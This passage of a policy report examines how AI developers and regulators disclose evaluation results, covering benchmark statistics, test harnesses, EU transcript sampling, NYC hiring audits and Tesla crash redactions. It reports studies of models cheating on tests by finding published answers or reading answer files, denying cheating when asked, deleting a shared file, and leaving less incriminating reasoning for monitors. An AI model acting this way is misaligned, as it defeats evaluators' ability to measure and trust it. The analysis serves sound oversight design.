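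In November, the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A lawsuit may be a slow way to get documents, but unlike SB 53's reporting rules, it lets the state seek the internal assessments behind the summaries.

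### Summaries of training data

The EU also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider describes the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data it used, and explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

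The template's cut-offs limit what readers can learn. For scraped data, a provider names the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A larger company that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably appear, but a novelist's personal website would not, whether or not the company had copied it. The list therefore fails the two-case test for the novelist, who would complain only if the company had copied the site.

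The size of the data is also reported only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (short pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

Authors and publishers want fuller lists because they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Developers object that a complete list would help competitors copy a dataset that cost a lot to assemble. The cut-offs are a compromise. It would be sensible to also require developers to tell a website's owner, on request, whether they used the site. That would help the novelist without revealing the whole list.

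Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. SB 53 does not address this, but a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

### Summaries of medical devices

For decades, the FDA has posted public summaries of the medical devices it clears, and they show how little a prescribed summary can contain. From 1995 to July 2023, it cleared 691 devices that use AI.

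| Information | Share of the 691 summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Training sample size | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity (the share of real cases the device catches) | 76.0% |
| Number of sites where the data came from | 81.6% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 95.5% |

The FDA may have seen more, because a manufacturer's application is longer than the summary. A hospital choosing between two products usually can't see the applications. If neither summary gives the sensitivity or describes the patients, the hospital can't tell which product would miss fewer heart attacks among its own patients.

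What the FDA requires manufacturers to show may explain part of this. It cleared 668 of the devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A summary can describe that equivalence without revealing how well either product works. Of the 510(k) summaries, 73% reported no safety assessment, compared with 45% for devices that went through the route for new kinds of product. The second group had only 20 devices, so the comparison is weak evidence.

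Comparisons with a predecessor can also let risk build up slowly. Suppose each new product makes 5% more errors than the last, and regulators treat that as equivalent. After ten generations, the error rate is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original, although no single increase looked important. AI developers now make similar comparisons, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, and the EU Code reduces duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer". A regulator can limit the drift by requiring developers to compare each new model with one fixed, fully tested reference as well as with its predecessor.

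### When a summary is better

Developers have good reasons to publish less than the full report. Prompts that got past a biological safeguard would help an attacker, and details of training methods would help competitors. Most people also have little time for a long report. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's 319-page card would take more than ten hours to read.

A long document can hide a problem about as well as a short one can if the important sentence is hundreds of pages in. OpenAI begins Astra's card with a seven-point overview, which it also published as a separate page. The fifth point is that the model's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a problem many readers would never have found in the body of the card.

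OpenAI's card also has a public changelog. Six days after release, the company expanded its discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing. Later it corrected some health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. The changelog entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers need the earlier version to see how large the error was. A regulator should require companies to keep every version available.

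These arguments support publishing a short document in addition to a full confidential one, but they rarely justify leaving out the conditions on which a conclusion depends. For example, saying that a conclusion holds only while the filter is on takes one line and gives an attacker very little information.

### Making a summary sentence checkable

One of the seven points in OpenAI's overview begins, "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol." OpenAI then gives some evidence, but people are most likely to repeat the opening sentence. Readers who see only that sentence can't tell what OpenAI measured or what would prove the claim wrong.

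The main figure is that Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour when OpenAI ran it on internal coding tasks in a simulation. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, but it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from OpenAI missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

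Suppose the examination caught 80% of Sol's real misbehaviour. If Astra misbehaved just as often, it would have needed to catch only about 38% of Astra's (0.47 × 80%) to produce the same drop in flags. So large a loss of visibility seems unlikely to explain everything, especially since Astra also did better in tests that looked at what the models actually did. But the headline should mention the problem. A checkable version might read:

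> In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags relied on the models' written reasoning, which may reveal less about Astra than about Sol. In adversarial tests of office work under the default rules on asking for confirmation, 3.0% of Astra's runs and 8.0% of Sol's had a misaligned outcome. OpenAI will withdraw the comparison if a review of the models' actions alone finds no difference.

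The last sentence is invented, and OpenAI might prefer another condition. The new version is much longer than the original but would still fit in a public summary, and it reveals no trade secrets or dangerous details. Anyone with the test records could recompute its figures, and a regulator would know which result should lead it to request a new assessment.

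## Reporting test results so that they can be checked

A developer that tests a model on 1,000 questions usually publishes one number, such as 80% correct. An official who sees only this aggregate score can't tell which questions the model got wrong, whether the test worked properly, or whether the model is really better than one that scored 78%. Item-level results, which show how the model did on each question, would help the official check these things. The developer normally has them already, so adding them to a report takes little extra work.

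### Comparing two models

Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 780. A different set of 1,000 similar questions would produce slightly different scores, so A's lead of 2 percentage points might be luck. The standard error of the lead is roughly how much it would typically vary from one set of questions to another. A lead smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be luck.

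An official who has only the totals must treat the scores as if the models had taken separate tests.

1. For a score p on n questions, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n. That gives 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.000160 for A and 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000 = 0.000172 for B.
2. The squared standard error of the gap is the sum of the two, 0.000332.
3. The square root is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The gap is only 1.1 standard errors, so A may be no better than B.

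But the models answered the same questions. Suppose the item-level results show that both were right on 770 questions, both were wrong on 190, only A was right on 30, and only B was right on 10. The official can then score each question +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise.

1. The average value is (30 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.02, which is the same 2-point gap.
2. The average of the squared values is (30 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.04. Subtracting the square of the average, 0.0004, leaves a variance of 0.0396.
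3. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0063, or 0.6 percentage points.

The gap is now more than three standard errors. The standard error shrank because most questions were easy for both models or hard for both, and those questions no longer add noise. A coin-toss comparison also shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 questions on which their results differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 450 tests.

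The same totals could also come from two models that are good at different things.

| Only A right | Only B right | Scores | Standard error of the gap | Is A better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 80% and 78% | 0.6 points | Very probably |
| 190 | 170 | 80% and 78% | 1.9 points | Impossible to say |

A report with only the two scores therefore fails the two-case test. In the first case, a hospital choosing between the models has a reason to prefer A. In the second, the hospital should look at which questions each model gets right.

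Item-level results can also show that a comparison is weak. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, so their results differed on only three problems. If either agent had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those three, the same agent would have solved all three one time in four by chance.

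Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, which often isn't true. In the same study, the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access and only 21 with it. According to Chandra and colleagues, the difference came largely from a set of linked problems in which an early sign error spoiled GLM's later answers, so those wrong answers are closer to one mistake than to several. An official can count linked questions as a group if they know which ones are linked, but they can't tell that from the totals.

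### Why an answer counts as wrong

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When they checked with the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions, and Astra was right in each case. This will probably happen more often as models overtake the people who write the tests.

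The team also explained the four problems that Opus failed with web access, and the explanations have little in common.

| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| Find an equation that produces a given curve | No agent solved it, and the question was deliberately a little imprecise |
| A calculation with specified starting data | Opus used the starting data from a published paper instead |
| A question involving an infinite series | Opus drew a wrong conclusion about how fast the series converges |
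| A problem in quantum field theory | Opus kept hitting its output limit and gave no answer, although it solved the problem without web access |

The score of 46 out of 50 counts the second and last failures equally, but a developer could fix the last one by changing a setting. The second is more worrying for anyone who plans to use the model with documents, because the model ignored what the user had specified.

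Customer-service tests have had worse problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. In nine tasks, the "correct" answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The benchmark's score is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Without the flawed tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

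The team first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed. This is a sensible way to find faults that lower scores, but it is much less likely to find faults that raise them, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. Developers have little reason to look for mistakes in their own favour, so a regulator that lets a developer correct its answer key should also check a sample of the answers marked right.

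Item-level results can also show that failures are concentrated in one group of questions, as with the medical model whose errors all concerned doses for children. To see this, an official needs a subject label for each question as well as the result. Some apparent weaknesses will be due to chance, though. An analyst who checks 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms, and should therefore test any suspicious group with new questions on the same subject before drawing a conclusion.

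### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It used a special set-up for OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

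The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar pair of scores in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The headline overstates the finding a little, since the harness explains the gap between the two scores but not the 62.7%.

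Small differences in this software can change test results a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and uses "compaction", which condenses a long history to make room for more. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

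Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. A standard set-up is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. The higher score is better evidence of what a skilled user could make the model do, which is what matters when the test concerns cyberattacks or biological weapons. A regulator should ask for both scores, with the full settings for each. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months apart, the score rose by about 8 points under the standard set-up and had almost no room to rise under the adapted one. Without both scores and their settings, someone could compare 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and conclude that the model had improved by 37 points.

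Weak test set-ups are common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests. The researchers used a language model to search some of the transcripts for signs of trouble. On three of the tests, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, but a developer that reported only the score could present failures caused by a broken browser as evidence that its model lacked a dangerous skill.

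### Cheating and leaked answers

A model can also pass a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents taking a web-research test had located its answers online. They also found that a ready-made agent in the official τ-Bench software came with worked examples taken from the test, but they discovered this only after paying for the runs. Neither problem shows up in a list of right and wrong answers, so an evaluator has to read the transcripts or have software read them.

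Cheating can substantially raise a model's test score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions and reading answer files on the test's own computers. Explicit warnings and a list of banned actions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning increased it in four models.

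Models don't reliably say whether they cheated, although asking them would take much less work than checking the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often failed to acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a developer still can't replace the transcripts with the model's own account.

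Cheating rates have the same weakness as other aggregate scores. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary work tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

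Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same 4% score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others. The first agent needs general monitoring, but the second might be safe to use once its owner blocks one kind of task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using. A company with no shared storage could ignore that failure, while for a hosting company it might be the only one that matters. A table with one row per scenario would let each company judge the agent on the scenarios relevant to it.

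Rates from different testers are even harder to compare. AISI defines cheating as any attempt to reach the goal by going outside a task's rules or scope. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Gray Swan's figures are based on different tasks and definitions, as well as different models.

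Transcripts also help readers distinguish ordinary failures that receive similar scores. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when simulated customers pushed for refunds or upgrades that the policy didn't allow.

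### A law that asks for aggregates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when a law prescribes the aggregate. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and must publish a summary. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

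impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor reports the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, but US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

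The result depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 62 of 120 (52%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 1.72 |

The tool selects women at a lower rate for each job but at a much higher rate overall, because most women applied for the job that was easier to get. The same paradox arose with the two fleets of self-driving cars. Under the law, each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the published summary would give women a ratio of 1.00 and men 0.58. A woman who read the summary would conclude that the tool favoured her.

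The city's rules don't require separate figures for each job, and they even let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling helps because small groups give unreliable ratios. Only two women were selected for job 2, so the 95% range for that job's ratio runs from about 0.13 to 2.0, and the tool might favour women there. But an auditor can deal with small numbers by publishing the counts for each job and letting readers combine them. Readers can't work out the figures for each job from the pooled ratio alone.

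Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that their tool wasn't covered. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A nil report giving the employer's reasons would have shown which explanation applied.

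Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the companies that sell the tools. Better figures in the summary would not solve that problem.

The city hasn't made up for these gaps through enforcement. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and a pooled ratio gives them little reason to suspect it.

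### Five transcripts per test

The European rules for the most capable models ask for much more. Measure 7.3 of the EU AI Office's Code of Practice covers the test results in the Model Report that a provider sends to the office. The provider must include all results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also explain:

- how it ran each evaluation, and which tests and tasks it used
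- how it scored the answers
- how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities
- how the scores compare with those of humans, other versions of the model and other settings.

This would have prevented the confusion over ARC-AGI-3, because a provider would have to report both set-ups and explain how they differ. The phrase "all results" is less clear, because a provider could reasonably read it as either the total for every test or the result for every question. The AI Office could settle this by stating that it expects item-level results in a standard file.

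The measure also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must also include any transcripts that materially affect its understanding of a risk, and must supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the office asks.

Five transcripts are enough to show what a test looks like and whether the scoring makes sense. They are far too few to find rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, one random transcript misses it with probability 1 − p, and n transcripts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

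1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 4.1% (the average cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.2) and n = 5, this comes to 1 − 0.959⁵, or about 19%.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 4.1% | 19% | 72 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

An official who reads five transcripts and finds no cheating can rule out only cheating that occurs in more than about 45% of runs, so the model may still cheat often.

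The office is more likely to see the behaviour if it appears across many tests. A provider that runs 20 relevant evaluations must supply 100 transcripts, and behaviour present in 4.1% of all runs would appear in at least one of them with a probability of over 98%. But if a model cheats in only one evaluation, the office has just five transcripts that could show it.

Reading 299 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. That is a lot of time for every test, but reasonable for the few that a release decision depends on. Long agent transcripts take longer to read. Readers also miss things, and one who notices the behaviour in only half of the transcripts that contain it would need to read about 600 to detect a 1% rate.

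Software can reduce this work. The provider could run a language model over every transcript to flag possible cheating. The office could then read a sample of the flagged transcripts to see how many flags were mistaken, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see how much cheating the software missed. Kapoor and colleagues had people check a sample of the transcripts that their software had flagged, which could not show how much it missed. Kirgis and colleagues instead recommend comparing the software's labels with human ones on transcripts that nobody used to write the software's instructions. They also suggest choosing examples with and without the behaviour the software is meant to flag.

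### Who draws the sample

Measure 7.3 requires random samples but doesn't specify who picks them or how. In practice the provider will, and a provider that doesn't like its first five transcripts could draw another five. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs. A set of five has only about a 17% chance of showing no misbehavior, but a provider that draws up to ten sets has an 84% chance of getting at least one such set. Each set would be random, and the report wouldn't mention the discarded ones.

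Most companies probably wouldn't do this on purpose. But an employee might discard a set because one run crashed or a transcript was confusing, which could have the same effect.

The AI Office could prevent the problem at almost no cost by choosing the transcripts itself:

1. The provider numbers every run of the evaluation, including those that crashed or that it later repeated, and sends the office the list with a hash of each transcript.
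2. The office picks numbers at random.
3. The provider sends those transcripts, and the office checks them against the hashes.

The hashes stop the provider from replacing an unfavorable transcript, but the provider could still leave runs off the list. The office can look for missing runs by comparing the list with billing records or the logs of the computers that ran the test.

The office should also sample transcripts of passes and failures separately. If a model fails a test 98% of the time, five transcripts drawn from all the runs will probably all be failures. When the test measures whether a model can help make a weapon, the office most needs to read the rare successes.

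Independent testing goes further than sampling. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't pick out their best runs if outsiders can repeat the test. To repeat it, outsiders need enough time and continued access to the same version of the model. Two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

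### Standards for reporting tests

Researchers have been asking for fuller reports for several years. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a short article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) asked researchers to break results down by the features of a problem that affect performance, and to release the result for every test item. Later proposals add detail to different parts of this idea.

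STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers how developers describe tests for chemical and biological dangers in their model reports. Developers who follow it explain why the test is relevant to a real threat, how they built and graded it, what they did to bring out the model's abilities, and how humans performed. A short template makes the standard easy to adopt. STREAM also calls for an example question and measures of uncertainty, but it mostly concerns the description of a test, so even if a developer followed it well, outsiders still might not be able to repeat the paired comparison of A and B.

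The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers more kinds of test. In January 2026, it published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, with advice on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Another NIST report from 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A developer reporting the first can give a score such as 80% without allowing for how the questions were chosen, but a buyer usually cares about the second and needs the standard error as well. These documents are voluntary guidance.

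A more basic obstacle is that every tester stores results differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, has proposed a shared schema called *Every Eval Ever*, which gives scores, settings and results for individual test items a common structure. Kirgis and colleagues also want transcript formats to be compatible, but they warn against settling on one format too early because the tools are still improving.

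These proposals mostly complement each other. A regulator could take its questions about method from STREAM and NIST, and require the results in a common file with one row for each attempt at each question.

| Field | What it lets an official do |
|---|---|
| Question number, the same for every model | Compare two models question by question |
| Group of linked questions, and subject | Avoid counting one mistake several times, and find weak areas |
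| Exact model version and set-up | Keep scores such as 70.3% and 100% apart |
| Attempt number | See how much the answer varies between runs |
| Model's answer, expected answer and mark | Find errors in the answer key |
| How the run ended: answered, refused, crashed or out of time | Separate a lack of skill from a fault in the set-up |
| Hash of the transcript | Check that nobody has changed it |

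The date and time of each run are also worth recording, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with a different one under the same name without notice.

The file would be small. A thousand questions with five attempts each make 5,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. The transcripts are larger, but the developer can store them and share them only when an official asks.

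### Secret questions and dangerous answers

Test-makers have a good reason to keep their questions private, because a published question may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then answer it from memory. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Chandra and colleagues published all 50 of their problems and expect some of the solutions to appear in print, so high scores on those problems will be weaker evidence of a model's ability in a few years.

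A tester can keep its questions secret and still publish the result for each one. To compare models A and B, an official needs only a table listing the 1,000 question numbers and whether each model answered correctly. The tester can also release some of the questions as examples and the rest when it retires the test. None of this reveals errors in the answer key while the test is in use, so someone outside the company still has to see the questions in confidence.

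When each developer writes its own private test, models from different companies never answer the same questions, so a regulator can't make a paired comparison however detailed the reports are. To compare companies, the regulator needs one tester to run the same private questions on every model.

Dangerous material needs stricter handling, because even a list of subjects with scores might show an attacker where a safeguard is weakest. The public version can leave out the subjects. For officials and outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues describe protections that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms that documents can't leave. They acknowledge that these protections take staff time and that a leak is still possible. For the most dangerous transcripts, a developer could reasonably insist on a reading room, as long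 as officials still choose which transcripts to read.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how a model reached the right answer matters because a test is supposed to predict how the model will behave elsewhere. A model that found the answer online will do well in the test and badly on a new problem. Some developers may object that only outcomes matter, and this objection is stronger when the shortcut would also be available and acceptable in real work. If a programmer may look up a published solution, an agent probably should be allowed to as well, and counting this as cheating would underrate the agent. If the developer reports the score both with and without the disputed runs, readers can decide for themselves whether to count those runs.

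## Deciding who sees the full report, a redacted copy or only totals

A regulator that receives a full report still has to decide who else may read it. It can black out passages in the public copy and keep the original, so its officials can still read everything. The redaction affects everyone else who might use the evidence or check what the officials did with it.

| Reader | What they can do with the evidence | What they need |
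|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Find the cause, question the company, order a fix | The full report, and underlying records on request |
| Other authorities and vetted researchers | Connect the event to cases of their own, and check the regulator's analysis | Narratives, versions and a way to match records |
| The public | Choose products, notice missing reports, ask why nobody has acted | What went wrong, in which version, and a denominator |

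Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, show how differently these readers can understand the same event.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The public could look up the month, city, speed and coded injury for each crash, but instead of the narrative they saw a notice that the text might contain confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi operators published their narratives.

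NHTSA had Tesla's narratives all along. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company claim confidentiality for only three of the public fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The agency receives all three, but withholds any that the company claims are confidential from the public file until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

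Without the crash narratives, Fortune (2026) concluded from the counts in February that human drivers were four times safer than Tesla's robotaxis by Tesla's own metrics. Tesla then filed updated reports that included the narratives, and 17 of them were public by mid-May. Electrek, a news site that had repeatedly criticised the secrecy, concluded in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault.

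That is roughly right, but "most" depends on how one counts. In *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, Alvarez (2026) sorted the 17 narratives into three groups. In eight crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. In seven, the automated system was driving when the car touched something, such as a pole, a kerb or a parked truck. In two, a remote human operator was driving. One of the seven involved a dog that ran into the road, and anyone who excuses the car for that crash can add it to the first eight, making nine of 17.

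The narratives don't settle whether Fortune was right either. Human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights, so an analyst who removes such crashes from Tesla's count has to remove them from the human figure too.

### What the codes showed without the narratives

A careful reader could have worked out part of this from the coded fields. Six of the eight crashes caused by others had a recorded speed of 0 mph, which suggests that somebody ran into a stationary car. The coded fields gave no similar clue about the remote operators. The table compares three of the reports, using copies of NHTSA's records from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) and related pages.

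| | Barricade | Kerb | SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | Engaged | Engaged | Engaged |
| Harm | Property damage only | Property damage only | Property damage only |
| Speed | 9 mph | 2 mph | 0 mph |
| Who caused the crash, from the narrative | A remote operator drove into it | The automated system reversed into it | The SUV's driver ran into the stopped Tesla |

The barricade and kerb crashes call for different action. One might require Tesla to retrain its remote operators or limit what they can do, and the other might require it to fix its software. But in these fields the two crashes differ only in speed.

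The code "engaged" in the barricade report is probably correct, because it also covers the 30 seconds before a crash. If a remote operator takes control ten seconds before hitting something, the crash is still coded "engaged". An analyst who reads that code as "the software was driving" will blame the software for the operator's mistake.

The form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and "Remote" is one of the choices. In the copy of the barricade report, the entry is "None", which NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines as no person being responsible for any part of the driving. The website may show blank fields as "None", since Electrek describes Tesla's earlier entries as either blank or listing someone inside the car. Either way, the field didn't identify the remote operator. Tesla first used "Remote" for a crash in Houston in May 2026, in which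 an operator drove into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

By October, Tesla had 36 robotaxi reports on file. In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, Lambert (2026) counted five crashes with a remote operator driving. Only three had the code, so a search by code alone would have missed the other two.

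Lambert also points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the database covers only crashes, so it leaves out takeovers that went well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in. Releasing the narratives therefore explained individual crashes but couldn't show what share of takeovers end in one.

Withholding a narrative can also hide the answers to coded questions. When a motor scooter hit a stopped Tesla in November 2025, the report listed what the car had collided with as "Other, see Narrative", as a copy on Platform Aeronaut shows, but the public couldn't see the narrative for months. Narratives also help readers catch errors. In a report from June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but the code for the car's movement was "Backing". Without the narrative, a reader would assume that the Tesla was reversing.

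The public narratives may be incomplete. Each updated report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces begins with a note that the update "only removes confidential or personally identifying information". The note could mean that Tesla dropped its claim to confidentiality, or that it cut some words before doing so, and only NHTSA can compare the versions to check.

### The crashes that are still redacted

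Tesla has kept redacting its reports on its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of these reports, and the software version and approved operating area in nearly all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

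Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, but this doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous. Electrek believes that Tesla's customers drive the most miles with driver assistance, and NHTSA warns that a company whose cars automatically send crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

The company says it would "suffer financial harm" without secrecy, because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. The 17 robotaxi narratives are some evidence against this. They mostly describe red lights, kerbs and parked trucks, and it is hard to see what a rival could learn from them. Reports about customers' cars could be more sensitive, though, because they involve private drivers and possible lawsuits.

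The redactions matter most when two crashes look alike. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live motorway lane, killing the Tesla's driver. Weeks later, a very similar crash happened in Mesa, Arizona. In both reports, driver assistance was engaged and the Tesla's speed was 0 mph. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped and that the Dutch approval file is also sealed.

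The system might have stopped the car because the driver was unresponsive, or braked for something that wasn't there. In the first case, engineers should look for a safer place to stop the car. In the second, the fault could affect every car with the same software. The public records don't distinguish between these cases or show whether the two cars had the same software version.

NHTSA can read the fields withheld from the public and ask Tesla for more information. When it opened an investigation into traffic violations, it listed Tesla's crash reports by number. Its investigators could read Tesla's narratives in those reports, but people who looked up the same numbers in the public file would usually have found the narrative missing.

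Other authorities may learn little more from these reports than the public does. Florida's troopers said they couldn't explain why the car in Lake Mary had stopped. The federal file recorded that driver assistance was engaged, but to find this, the troopers would have needed to know that the report existed and which one it was. Electrek has asked the investigating agencies whether police received Tesla's raw data or only its interpretation. A regulator could help by sending the full report to the police force handling the crash.

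### How journalists matched reports to deaths

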